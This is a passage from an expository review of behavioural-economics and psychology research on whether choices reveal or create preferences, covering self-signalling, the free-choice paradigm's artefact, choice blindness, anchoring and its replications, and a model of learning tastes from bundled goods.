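Now suppose the charity pays its donors, perhaps with a gift, and this raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.7. Giving is now weaker evidence of generosity, because most selfish people do it too:

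(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

If she doesn't give, the probability she assigns to being generous falls to 0.2 without the gift and 0.25 with it. Giving rather than not giving therefore raises that probability by 0.6 without the gift, but by only about 0.31 with it. If being sure that she was generous, rather than sure that she was selfish, were worth £10 to her, the benefit of giving to her self-image would be worth £6 without the gift and about £3.10 with it. A £2 gift would then make her less inclined to give, even though it makes the average person more inclined to. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed this kind of reasoning in a 2011 paper on identity and morals, and economists have used it to explain fines that displace moral motives.

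Some evidence suggests that people act to produce good news about themselves. In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had 38 students hold an arm in cold water before and after exercising. Before the second immersion, they told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others the reverse. Most students' tolerance shifted in the direction that implied a healthy heart, but only nine admitted to trying to change it. The students could not have improved their hearts this way, so their most likely motive was to get a result that suggested their hearts were healthy.

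In the charity example, the woman's preferences are fixed, but she is unsure how generous she is, and her behaviour changes her beliefs about this. Self-signalling is therefore easier to reconcile with stable tastes than it may look, although her new beliefs could still affect her behaviour for years. If she reasons correctly, her beliefs about herself also can't be too flattering on average. With or without the gift, the probability that she is generous, averaged over whether she gives, stays at 0.5. To keep a flattering self-image, people have to forget the times they didn't give or make excuses for them, and Bénabou and Tirole argue that people do both.

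The same arithmetic raises a problem for self-perception in experiments like the replication, where only 111 students refused to write an essay. Suppose 98% of supporters of higher fees and 96% of opponents would write it. A student who initially thinks they are equally likely to be either should then raise the probability that they are a supporter only from 0.5 to 0.505 after writing it. Anyone who draws a stronger conclusion has underestimated how readily people do what an experimenter asks. People may well make that mistake, but they would then be misreading their behaviour rather than learning from it.

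### Can rationalising be useful?

In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can benefit from making up reasons for what they have done. In rationalisation, as Cushman defines it, a person acts, then invents beliefs and desires that did not cause the action but would have made it sensible, and often adopts them. This goes further than Bem's theory, in which people try to discover an attitude they already have. On Cushman's account, the desire may not have existed until the person invented it, so behaviour can create a preference.

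Cushman starts from the observation that reasoning is only one source of behaviour. Instincts, habits and social norms also guide people, and often carry information they have never put into words. Suppose a man always walks past a certain restaurant without knowing why. His habit may have begun with several bad meals that he has since forgotten. If he decides that he avoids the place because he dislikes greasy food, he has made up the explanation, but he can now use it to avoid a bad restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions because they move information from habits and norms into a form that people can reason with.

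The main objection is that rationalisation is only as good as whatever caused the behaviour. If the man avoids the restaurant because a rival's advertising put him off, or because he once had an argument there, his new dislike of greasy food will mislead him when he chooses other restaurants. The students who wrote about tuition fees did so because an experimenter asked them to, and the request contained no information about whether fees should rise. People who rationalise an addiction are in a worse position, since they give themselves a reason to continue a harmful habit. In a reply to Cushman, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn adds that people mostly rationalise to protect a good opinion of themselves. If so, they will pick the most flattering explanation of what they did, which may not be the most accurate.

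Cushman can allow for all of these cases, because the argument requires only that rationalisation helps on average. Whether it does depends on how often people's unreasoned behaviour has a good cause and how often they guess that cause roughly right, and nobody has measured either. The argument is most convincing for old habits and customs that have had many chances to go wrong, such as ways of preparing food, and least convincing for things people did once under pressure from someone else.

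## Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Dissonance theory predicts that people will like something more after choosing it because they want to quiet their doubts, and self-perception theory predicts the same because they take the choice as a sign of their tastes. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change if choosing causes the change in liking rather than revealing a preference the person already had. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart, and for about 50 years most researchers relied on an experiment that could not distinguish them.

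### Brehm's procedure and its flaw

Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice procedure in 1956. A person first rates or ranks a set of items, such as posters or holiday destinations. She then chooses between two that she placed close together, and finally she rates everything again. Researchers calculate

spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

If a woman rates two posters 5 each, chooses one, and then rates the chosen poster 6 and the rejected one 4, her ratings have spread by 2. Dozens of experiments found that ratings spread in this direction after a choice, and psychologists took it as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

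In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that ratings can spread apart even when preferences stay the same. Suppose the woman's true liking is 6 for poster A and 4 for poster B, but her ratings are a little erratic and she gives both a 5. She will usually choose A, because she likes it more. Her second ratings will average 6 and 4, since she has no reason to repeat the same errors, so the average spread is 2. If she chooses B by mistake, it is −2. If she chooses A nine times in ten, the overall average is 1.6.

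The woman's own choice decides which poster counts as "chosen", and that choice reflects tastes that her first ratings did not capture. A control group that rates twice without choosing does not solve this problem. On average, about a quarter of people choose the item they first rated lower. Researchers who followed Brehm's method excluded these people from the choosing group but kept similar people in the control group, because they could not identify them.

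Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved apart, and they moved further apart after hard choices than easy ones, which psychologists had treated as a sign of dissonance. When both items were attractive, the rejected item's rating fell more than the chosen one's rose, and when both were unattractive, the reverse happened. Dissonance theory predicts this too, because giving up something good and accepting something bad are the uncomfortable parts of a choice. Finding these patterns in the older experiments therefore does not show that choosing changed people's preferences.

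### Spreading can also be negative

Chen and Risen claimed to prove that fixed preferences always produce positive spreading on average. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the proof is wrong. It assumes that if someone rates A three points above B today, she will on average rate it three points above B next time. But a large gap is often partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink.

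Suppose the woman's true ratings are 6 for A and 5 for B, and she first gives them 7 and 4. She probably chooses A. Her second ratings average 6 and 5, so A falls by a point, B rises by a point, and the spread is −2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that, under mild assumptions, fixed preferences produce positive spreading when the two first ratings are equal, as in the example with two 5s. In their simulations, spreading was positive for small gaps between the first ratings and negative for larger ones.

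Brehm's procedure still fails as a test, because a sound test would show an average effect of zero for people whose preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still think the older experiments are informative. They argue that if the bias can go either way, decades of positive results probably reflect something real, unless researchers left the negative ones unpublished. This defence seems weak for experiments on dissonance. These experiments usually offer people items with similar ratings, since those choices should be the most uncomfortable, and the bias tends to be positive when ratings are similar.

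### Repairing the experiment

Chen and Risen's own solution was to change the order of the steps. One group ranks the items, chooses between them and ranks them again, while another ranks them twice before choosing. The second group's choices also reveal their tastes, but come too late to affect either ranking. If the chosen and rejected items move further apart in the first group's rankings than in the second's, that is evidence that choosing had an effect.

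One study had students rank 15 art prints and choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) used the same two task orders with 123 people and 108 sweet snacks.

| Experiment | Spread when people chose before the second rating | Spread when people chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, 80 students | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
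| Chen and Risen, 100 students | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |
| Lee and Daunizeau, 123 people | 5.03 points | 2.64 points |

The difference in the first experiment was not statistically significant. Each student had made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen posters, so they may have felt little need to justify each choice. In the second experiment, students knew they would get the print they picked, and the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The difference was clear in Lee and Daunizeau's experiment, where each person made dozens of choices. In the last two experiments, about half as much spreading appeared when the choice came too late to cause it.

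Another fix is to make sure the choice cannot reflect existing preferences. In a blind-choice experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed nonsense strings. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. The effect was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Some critics also doubt that picking between options people cannot see counts as choosing.

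In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues studied the effect of choice without asking people to choose between two equally rated items. For example, someone who rated two items 5 would be offered one against an item she rated 8 and the other against an item she rated 2. She would probably reject the first and choose the second. The original analysis dropped cases where people chose unexpectedly, and Izuma and Murayama point out that this reintroduces some of the old bias. A second analysis kept every case and still found a change in ratings.

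Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a larger test with real money and committed to their analysis before collecting data. One of their gambles paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. They randomly assigned people to see gambles like this beside either plainly worse ones, for example with a top prize 20p lower, or plainly better ones, so that the first group would choose the original gambles and the second would reject them. Everyone then chose between each original gamble and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people analysed, those who had earlier chosen the original gambles picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

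This is good evidence that choosing does not automatically make an option more attractive, but weaker evidence about the two psychological theories. Someone who takes the better of two gambles gives up nothing, so she has no dissonance to relieve, and an observer would learn only that she likes money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also separate this question from the effect of choices that involve a sacrifice.

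### Children, monkeys and infants

If young children and animals also like things more after choosing them, the effect probably doesn't depend on complex reasoning or an adult's wish to look consistent. In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom tested four-year-olds with stickers and capuchin monkeys with M&Ms. They found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let her choose between two of them, then let her choose between the rejected sticker and the third. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, against 53% when the experimenter had made the first choice for them.

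Chen and Risen objected that 50% is the wrong benchmark. Call the items A, B and C, and suppose the child has slight preferences among them that the first test missed. If she takes A over B, only three rankings are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of these three, so a child with fixed preferences who always follows them should then take B over C only a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

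The team tried again in 2010 with choices that could not reflect preferences. Children chose without seeing the objects, and monkeys only seemed to choose what they received. Izuma and Murayama accept this part of the design but not how the team measured the results. The children's second choice was also blind, so it could not show what they liked. The monkeys made ten further choices, and if choosing changes preferences, those choices could have changed the monkeys' preferences too.

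*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports more recent evidence from seven experiments with 189 babies too young to talk. According to Medical Xpress' *Babies' random choices become their preferences* (2020), babies came to disfavour a toy they had not chosen, and the effect disappeared when researchers chose for them. This comparison alone does not answer Chen and Risen, because a researcher's choice reveals nothing about the baby. To show that choosing changed the babies' preferences, the experiments need babies who had no preference between the first toys. The researchers say that neither novelty nor an existing preference guided the choices. If they are right, the infant results are better evidence than those from the 2007 experiment.

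### Pooling the repaired experiments

Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from corrected designs and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The estimate was 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional procedure.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies, covering 2,191 people, that used versions of the procedure designed to remove the artefact. The average effect was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They still found the effect when they used several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias could explain it. In a comparison of two groups, an effect of this size would mean that a random person from the choosing group shows more spreading than a random person from the control group about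 61% of the time.

This is the best evidence that the artefact does not fully explain the results, and it makes an effect of exactly zero hard to believe. The size of the effect is less certain, because the studies average only 51 people each and tests for publication bias can miss selective reporting. The effect of free choice in essay-writing experiments had also looked solid in meta-analyses until the 39-laboratory replication. A similar multi-laboratory test using Chen and Risen's two orders would estimate the size better than pooling more small studies.

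### Changing one's mind before choosing

Even a perfect version of Chen and Risen's design cannot show whether any extra spreading comes from choosing or from comparing the options. The group that chooses before the second rating also spends time comparing the options before it, while the other group does both afterward.

Lee and Daunizeau think much of the change in liking happens before the choice, so people may be "choosing what they have come to like". In their account, people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each option. If two options seem close, they think harder, notice things they had overlooked and revise their estimates until they feel confident enough to choose. A person deciding between two biscuits may remember that one of them always goes soft. She rates it lower after choosing the other, but she already liked it less when she chose.

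This makes different predictions from the theory that people reduce dissonance after choosing.

| | Dissonance reduced after choosing | Values refined while deciding |
|---|---|---|
| When ratings move apart | After the choice | Before the choice |
| People who were surer of their first ratings | Larger spread | Smaller spread |
| People who feel more confident in the choice | Smaller spread | Larger spread |

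The last two rows assume that someone unsure of her ratings has more to work out, and that successful thinking makes her more confident and widens the gap between the options. Dissonance should instead be worst when a person feels she may have chosen wrongly. Lee and Daunizeau's results matched the right-hand column on both points. They admit that dissonance theorists had never stated the prediction about certainty, and a defender of the theory could reject it. The prediction about confidence follows more naturally from dissonance theory, so its failure is stronger evidence against it.

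Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, directly tested when people's ratings change. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose within 50 pairs and rate the snacks again. One group rated both snacks in each pair on 100-point scales just before clicking on the one they preferred. By then, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected snacks had widened by 4.0 points from the first ratings, but in the final ratings it was only 2.1 points wider. Another group gave ratings instead of clicking, and the higher-rated snack counted as chosen. Their gap had widened by 6.5 points at the time of the choice and 2.2 at the end. Decisions tended to be faster and more confident when the gap widened more during the choice.

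The figure of 6.5 probably overstates the change. People in that group had to move the two sliders apart to express any choice, so random error in their ratings partly determined which snack counted as chosen. The figure of 4.0 is more convincing because those people made their choices separately from their ratings, and Lee and Holyoak's simulations suggest that random error cannot explain all of the spreading.

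The timing counts against the idea that spreading begins only after people have committed themselves. The later shrinkage also does not fit the idea that people are only refining their estimates of how much they like each option, since a better estimate should last. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people exaggerate the difference between the options while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that the exaggeration then fades. Only the part that remains could be a changed preference, and some of that may be a more accurate reading of a preference the person already had.

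### Defending a choice one did not make

To show that believing they chose something can change how much people like it, researchers need people to deliberate, choose, and then believe they chose the other option. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, did this with a card trick. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the person pointed to a card, the experimenter slid it across and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face instead.

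People noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said only at the end that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness and have also found it with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and political opinions.

After explaining each choice, people rated both faces. They then went through all the pairs again without any tricks, and finally rated the faces one at a time.

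| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the originally chosen face, first ratings (10-point scale) | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| People choosing the same face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final ratings | 1.2 | 0.2 |

These figures include the swaps that people noticed. Among unnoticed swaps, people returned to their original choice only 43.8% of the time. That lower figure is harder to interpret, since people who barely preferred one face would be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their choice anyway.

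The main comparison avoids Chen and Risen's objection because the experimenter decided when to swap the cards. Nor can the result be explained by people refining their preferences before choosing, since any thinking they did had led them to the other face. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception as the explanation. In related work, people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that missed swaps caused no surprise or conflict that people would need to relieve.

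People who missed a swap also looked at the rejected face for longer, so the team ran a second experiment to test whether mere exposure explained the effect. Without the rating stage, people repeated their original choice 61.6% of the time after a swap and 83.3% of the time otherwise. Another group openly looked for ten seconds at the face they had rejected, and repeated their choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they looked at the face they had chosen. This ten-point difference was not significant, and Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism. But each group had only 20 people, so exposure could still account for part of the effect.

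People may also have persuaded themselves, as the students in the tuition-fee experiment may have done, because they had to give reasons for liking the face in their hand. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of believing one has chosen a face from the effect of explaining why. An experiment could help to separate the two by openly giving people a face they had rejected and asking them to list its attractions.

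### How much changes, and for how long

The corrected effects are small in everyday terms. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, choosing widened the gap between the chosen and rejected prints by about one place in a ranking of 15, counting the movement of both prints. Choice blindness produced a larger effect of 0.73 standard deviations in the final ratings, but the swap mostly erased people's original preference and did not, on average, replace it with an equally strong preference for the other face.

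Most experiments measure ratings again within the same session, and the little evidence available suggests that the effect shrinks over time. Lee and Holyoak found that between a third and a half of the spread they recorded during the choice remained in the final ratings, which followed directly. They cite other work in which the spread shrank after about ten days, or after only 15 minutes of other tasks.

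Two studies seem to show longer effects. Géraldine Coppin and colleagues found that, a week later, people still gave higher ratings to smells they had chosen to pay for. But Johansson and colleagues point out that these people decided whether to pay before they knew what the smell would be, so they may have been justifying the expense. In 2012, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported changes in ratings that lasted three years. Izuma and Murayama note that people made the control choices three years after the others, when they may have chosen more or less erratically, and that the paper did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

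A small effect could still matter if each choice made the next one more likely. Johansson and colleagues describe how this might happen. Someone accidentally picks the option she likes less, infers that she likes it, and picks it again. But the effect of one choice would have to last until the next, and people often buy the same sort of thing days or weeks apart. Choosing between options she likes almost equally may make someone prefer the chosen one for a while, but a lasting attachment to a brand of coffee more likely comes from drinking it.

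## Preferences constructed or discovered at the moment of choice

Experiments on whether choosing changes liking usually offer things people can already judge to some degree, such as snacks, posters or faces. People may have no settled liking for an unfamiliar option. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that in such cases people often construct a preference at the moment of choice from cues in the question and the setting. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the opposite view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people already have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are.

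Both views allow a person's answers to be erratic at first and steady later, so that pattern does not distinguish between them. If Plott is right, people with the same tastes should converge on the same ranking as they gain experience, regardless of where they started or how the question is worded. Slovic and Lichtenstein's view allows people to become consistent with their own earlier answers while still differing from each other as much as they did at the start. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that they say most researchers hold, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on more stable ones later.

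### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for construction is preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. A typical pair of gambles looks like this:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose to play a safe gamble over a risky one, and these same people often set a higher minimum selling price for the risky one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the risky gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

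No single ranking can produce both answers. Suppose a woman prefers the safe gamble but values it at $3.50 and the risky one at $5. A dealer could buy the safe gamble from her for $3.50, sell her the risky one for $5, and then let her swap it for the safe one. She would own the safe gamble again but have $1.50 less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people choosing between gambles look mainly at the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the prize and don't adjust far enough downwards. Plott and David Grether suspected that the effect came from careless answers. In 1979 they tried to eliminate it by using real money and tighter controls, but it persisted.

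Later experiments supported Plott's view more. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu had people make trades like the dealer's and found that most stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds. This is consistent with discovery, but people may only have learned to avoid answers that cost them money. Someone can remove the contradiction either by lowering her price for the risky gamble or by choosing it instead, and she can't tell from her losses which answer was mistaken.

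### A price taken from an identity number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have settled values for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They had a reason to be honest, because a random draw set the price and their stated maximum determined only whether they bought.

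This starting number is called an anchor. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. The averages for an ordinary bottle of wine were $27.91 and $8.64. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because people's valuations are sensibly ordered but their starting level is arbitrary.

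Because the students might have been unsure about the quality or resale value of the goods, the team next tested an experience that people could sample in full and could not resell, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In one experiment, 90 students heard it and said whether they would listen again for a sum of money formed from three digits of their social security number. They then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those with above-median numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for the rest.

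The order of the questions mattered too:

| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Each group asked for more money for longer sounds. But students who started with the shortest sound adjusted upwards from their first price, and those who started with the longest adjusted downwards, so one group asked for $1.91 more than the other for the same five minutes.

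Students may have treated the anchor as a hint about what the sound was worth. To check this, the team played three different sounds to 44 people, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three numbers, so people using them as information should have reached similar prices. Instead, those who began with the 90-cent anchor asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who began with the 10-cent anchor.

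It is less clear whether the anchor changed how much people disliked the sound. The 90 students also ranked it against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, and the anchor did not affect its rank. They may have had a stable dislike of the noise but no idea how to express it in dollars. In another experiment, 59 people traded the sound against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar, with no money involved. Those first asked about one minute of sound would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162. This shows that the anchoring effect is not confined to money, but these people also had to turn a dislike into a number. A defender of stable preferences could still argue that people know what they like but are bad at quantifying it.

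### Paying for a poetry reading, or being paid

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people know if an experience is good or bad. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who persuades his friends to pay for the chance to paint a fence. Ariely told 146 students that he would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. Half were asked if they would pay $2 to attend, and half if they would attend if paid $2. All then learned that the reading would be free. Of those first asked about paying, 35% wanted to be told the time and place, compared with 8% of those first asked about being paid.

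The first question might have suggested that the reading was a treat or a chore. In a later version, 81 students heard a minute of the poetry before answering. The sheet showed both questions, and the last digit of each student's social security number decided which one to answer, so students had no good reason to take the question as a sign of quality. The gap remained, with 49% willing to attend for free after considering whether they would pay, and 9% after considering whether they would attend if paid.

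On average, however, students in both groups had to be paid to attend the reading. Those who had considered paying needed $1.13, and the others needed $4.46. The question changed whether many individual students valued the reading positively or negatively, but it did not make the reading attractive to the typical student. The researchers also chose the reading because it was ambiguous, and accepted that some experiences are plainly good or bad.

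### Why orderly choices are not enough

Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people can respond sensibly to prices without knowing what things are worth to them, although economists often take such responses as a sign that they do know. Suppose a shopper with £100 spends a random share of it on wine, with every share equally likely. At £5 a bottle she buys ten bottles on average, and at £10 she buys five. Her demand falls as the price rises, although she has no preference for any amount of wine.

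Memory can produce consistency in a similar way. Suppose a woman knows only that she would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine. Someone offers it at $25 and she happens to accept. When she later sees a better wine at $25, she has to accept that too or contradict herself. If she remembers all her choices and keeps later ones consistent with them, she will never violate the axioms of revealed preference, and by Afriat's theorem, some utility function will fit them. If she had refused the first bottle, a different utility function would have fitted her later choices equally well.

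A record of one person's choices therefore can't show whether an accident set the level of her valuations. To find out, researchers have to compare people who were randomly assigned different starting points, as the anchoring experiments do. Those experiments count against the idea of stable preferences only to the extent that their results hold up.

### Weaker replications

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the products experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using computer-generated anchors. In the original experiment, correlations between anchor and valuation ran from 0.32 to 0.52. When 79 students named selling prices for six similar goods, the correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. A sample of that size would very probably have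 detected effects as large as the original ones. A second group named buying prices, and the anchor had no significant effect on them.

The original study took place in a classroom, with older students and different goods. It also used social security numbers as anchors, which may seem less arbitrary than a computer's random numbers. In an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, a third of participants thought their number was informative. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small.

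They also tested 108 students on simple lotteries and found no anchoring, which they attribute to people's greater familiarity with risky choices. That explanation is doubtful, since preference reversals also involve simple gambles. It may matter more that people can calculate an obvious answer for these lotteries, which they can't do for a scream. The students valued a 50% chance of $100 at $47 on average, close to the $50 that simple arithmetic gives, and the instructions implicitly encouraged them to reason that way.

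Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with sounds, and in 2014 reported a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They also explained why one surprising result should not persuade anyone. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and that experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time and find an effect that doesn't exist 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, experiments will support 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so a single positive result is right only 64% of the time. If an independent replication succeeds, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises to 97%, and if it fails, the probability drops to 27%.

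This arithmetic is a little unfair to the 2003 paper, which reported six experiments, several with results that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. The disagreement seems more likely to come from differences in procedure or in the people tested than from luck. But if small differences of that kind can remove the effect, it is a poor basis for claims about consumers in general.

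Anchoring itself is well established. In 2014 a project led by Richard Klein repeated classic anchoring experiments on factual questions in 36 samples and found stronger effects than the originals. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgments of many kinds, finds an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after correction for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well. For prices, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled the available studies in 2021 and found a moderate effect, smaller than the one for factual questions.

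A shopper who offers more for a wine after seeing a high list price may be treating the price as evidence of quality, which is consistent with having stable tastes. Anchoring effects are strong evidence against stable values only when the anchor carries no information, and the evidence for anchoring is weakest in those cases.

### Whether markets teach people what they want

If Plott's hypothesis is right, people who trade often should show fewer anomalies. John List tested this in 2003 at a show for sports-card collectors. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the items at random, about half should have swapped if owning an item didn't affect how much they wanted it. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with about 23% of ordinary collectors, and collectors who traded more often behaved more like the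 dealers.

People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. In a later experiment, List randomly gave some inexperienced collectors practice in trading, which made them more willing to swap. This is better evidence that experience removes reluctance to trade, though it concerns attachment to possessions rather than arbitrary prices. The closest test of arbitrary prices is a field experiment by Jonathan Alevy and colleagues, which found no effect of anchors on what people would pay for peanuts and sports cards.

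A market can also spread an arbitrary value. In the 2003 paper, Ariely and colleagues put 53 students in groups of six to eight to bid against one another for payment to listen to the scream. Some groups first considered an offer of 10 cents and others an offer of $1. Average bids for 60 seconds of sound were 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the two sets of groups did not converge.

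Everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, so seeing one another's bids could only reinforce its effect. Buyers in most markets have different histories, and their errors may partly cancel out. Even then, agreement on a price is weak evidence that anyone has discovered a preference. If a student lowers her bid because others bid less, she has learned what they will accept but nothing about how much she minds the noise.

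### When a seller arranges the experience

Discovery also depends on what people get to try. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them, and a provider who chooses what she experiences. With two goods, her enjoyment is

*u* = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *ε*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts she consumes, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are her true tastes for them, *α* is a known baseline and *ε* is random variation from one occasion to the next. She estimates her tastes by finding the values that best fit her past experience. When something turns out better or worse than she predicted, she revises her estimates.

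Suppose a curry and a pickle are each worth £4 to a diner, but she thinks the curry is worth £5 and the pickle £1. A restaurant serves them only together, so she expects £6 of enjoyment and gets £8. If she is equally unsure about both and random variation is negligible, she splits the credit and now values the curry at £6 and the pickle at £2. Her estimate of the curry was already too high and is now further off. She now expects £8 from the pair, which is what she gets, so eating there again gives her no reason to change her mind. Tasting the pickle alone once would correct both errors, because she would find it is worth £4 and could infer from the pair's £8 value that the curry is worth £4 too.

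A provider who knows her errors can exploit them. If the restaurant later sells the curry alone, it can charge £6 for something worth £4 to her. The £2 she overpays is a transfer to the restaurant, but £1 of value is also lost if the restaurant would otherwise have sold her a dish that costs the same to make and is worth £5 to her.

Providers usually don't know people's true tastes, but they can still slow people's learning about those tastes by repeating whatever combination is already most common. Suppose a consumer has eaten two foods together eight times and each alone once. The variance of her estimate of each taste is then 0.53 times the variance of the random variation *ε*. Eight more meals of the pair reduce it only to 0.52, because she learns only about the total, which she already knows well. Two more tastings, one of each food alone, would instead reduce it to 0.28, because they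 help her separate the two tastes.

Della Lena and colleagues compare the repeated combination to bestseller lists and other recommendations that favour what is already popular. In their model, a monopolist who knows neither the consumer's tastes nor her errors prefers to repeat a combination when it expects new experiences to disappoint her. If it expects them to please her, it does better by offering unusual combinations. Bundling can therefore also help consumers discover what they like. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that many people bought Microsoft Office for its word processor and came to value the spreadsheet because it was included.

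These results are theoretical, and the paper's one application to data, which treats films as bundles of actors, is only illustrative. The model also gives the consumer little power to experiment, so the results apply best where sampling things separately is costly or impossible. A diner who can order pickle as a side dish, for example, can get around the restaurant's design by buying it separately.

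The model's main lesson for the dispute between Slovic and Plott is that unstable valuations don't prove that people lack preferences. A consumer with fixed tastes may revise her view of the curry after eating something else because she has eaten the two together before. The model does not explain why an identity number would affect how much she would pay for wine, since the number contains no information about how the wine tastes.

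It also assumes that tasting reveals a preference without altering it. If repeated exposure increases liking, a provider who controls what people try also influences what they come to like.

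## How other people's choices shape taste

Restaurants, bestseller lists and friends can all influence what a person tries. Suppose a woman starts listening to a band after her friends do. She may have inferred from their choice that the band is probably worth trying. She may also get more out of the band because her friends listen to it, since she can go to concerts with them and join in their conversations. She may want their approval, or the status that comes from liking the right band. Or her taste may have changed, so that she now enjoys the music itself more than she would have before.

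Only the last of these is a change in her taste for the music. In the other cases she still wants what she wanted before (good music, company, a good reputation), but her friends have changed the best way to get it. Stigler and Becker explained fashion this way. Approval can be a powerful motive on its own, especially where a group punishes the wrong choice, as with forbidden foods.

To show that friends have changed how much a woman likes a band, researchers have to rule out other reasons for her choosing it. She should already know the music well enough to learn nothing new about it from her friends' opinion, and she should choose it even when nobody will listen with her or find out. By Bowles's test, the effect should also outlast her time with those friends. Researchers also need to compare her with someone who heard the band just as often without those friends, because repeated exposure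 may increase liking by itself.

### Eight copies of one music market

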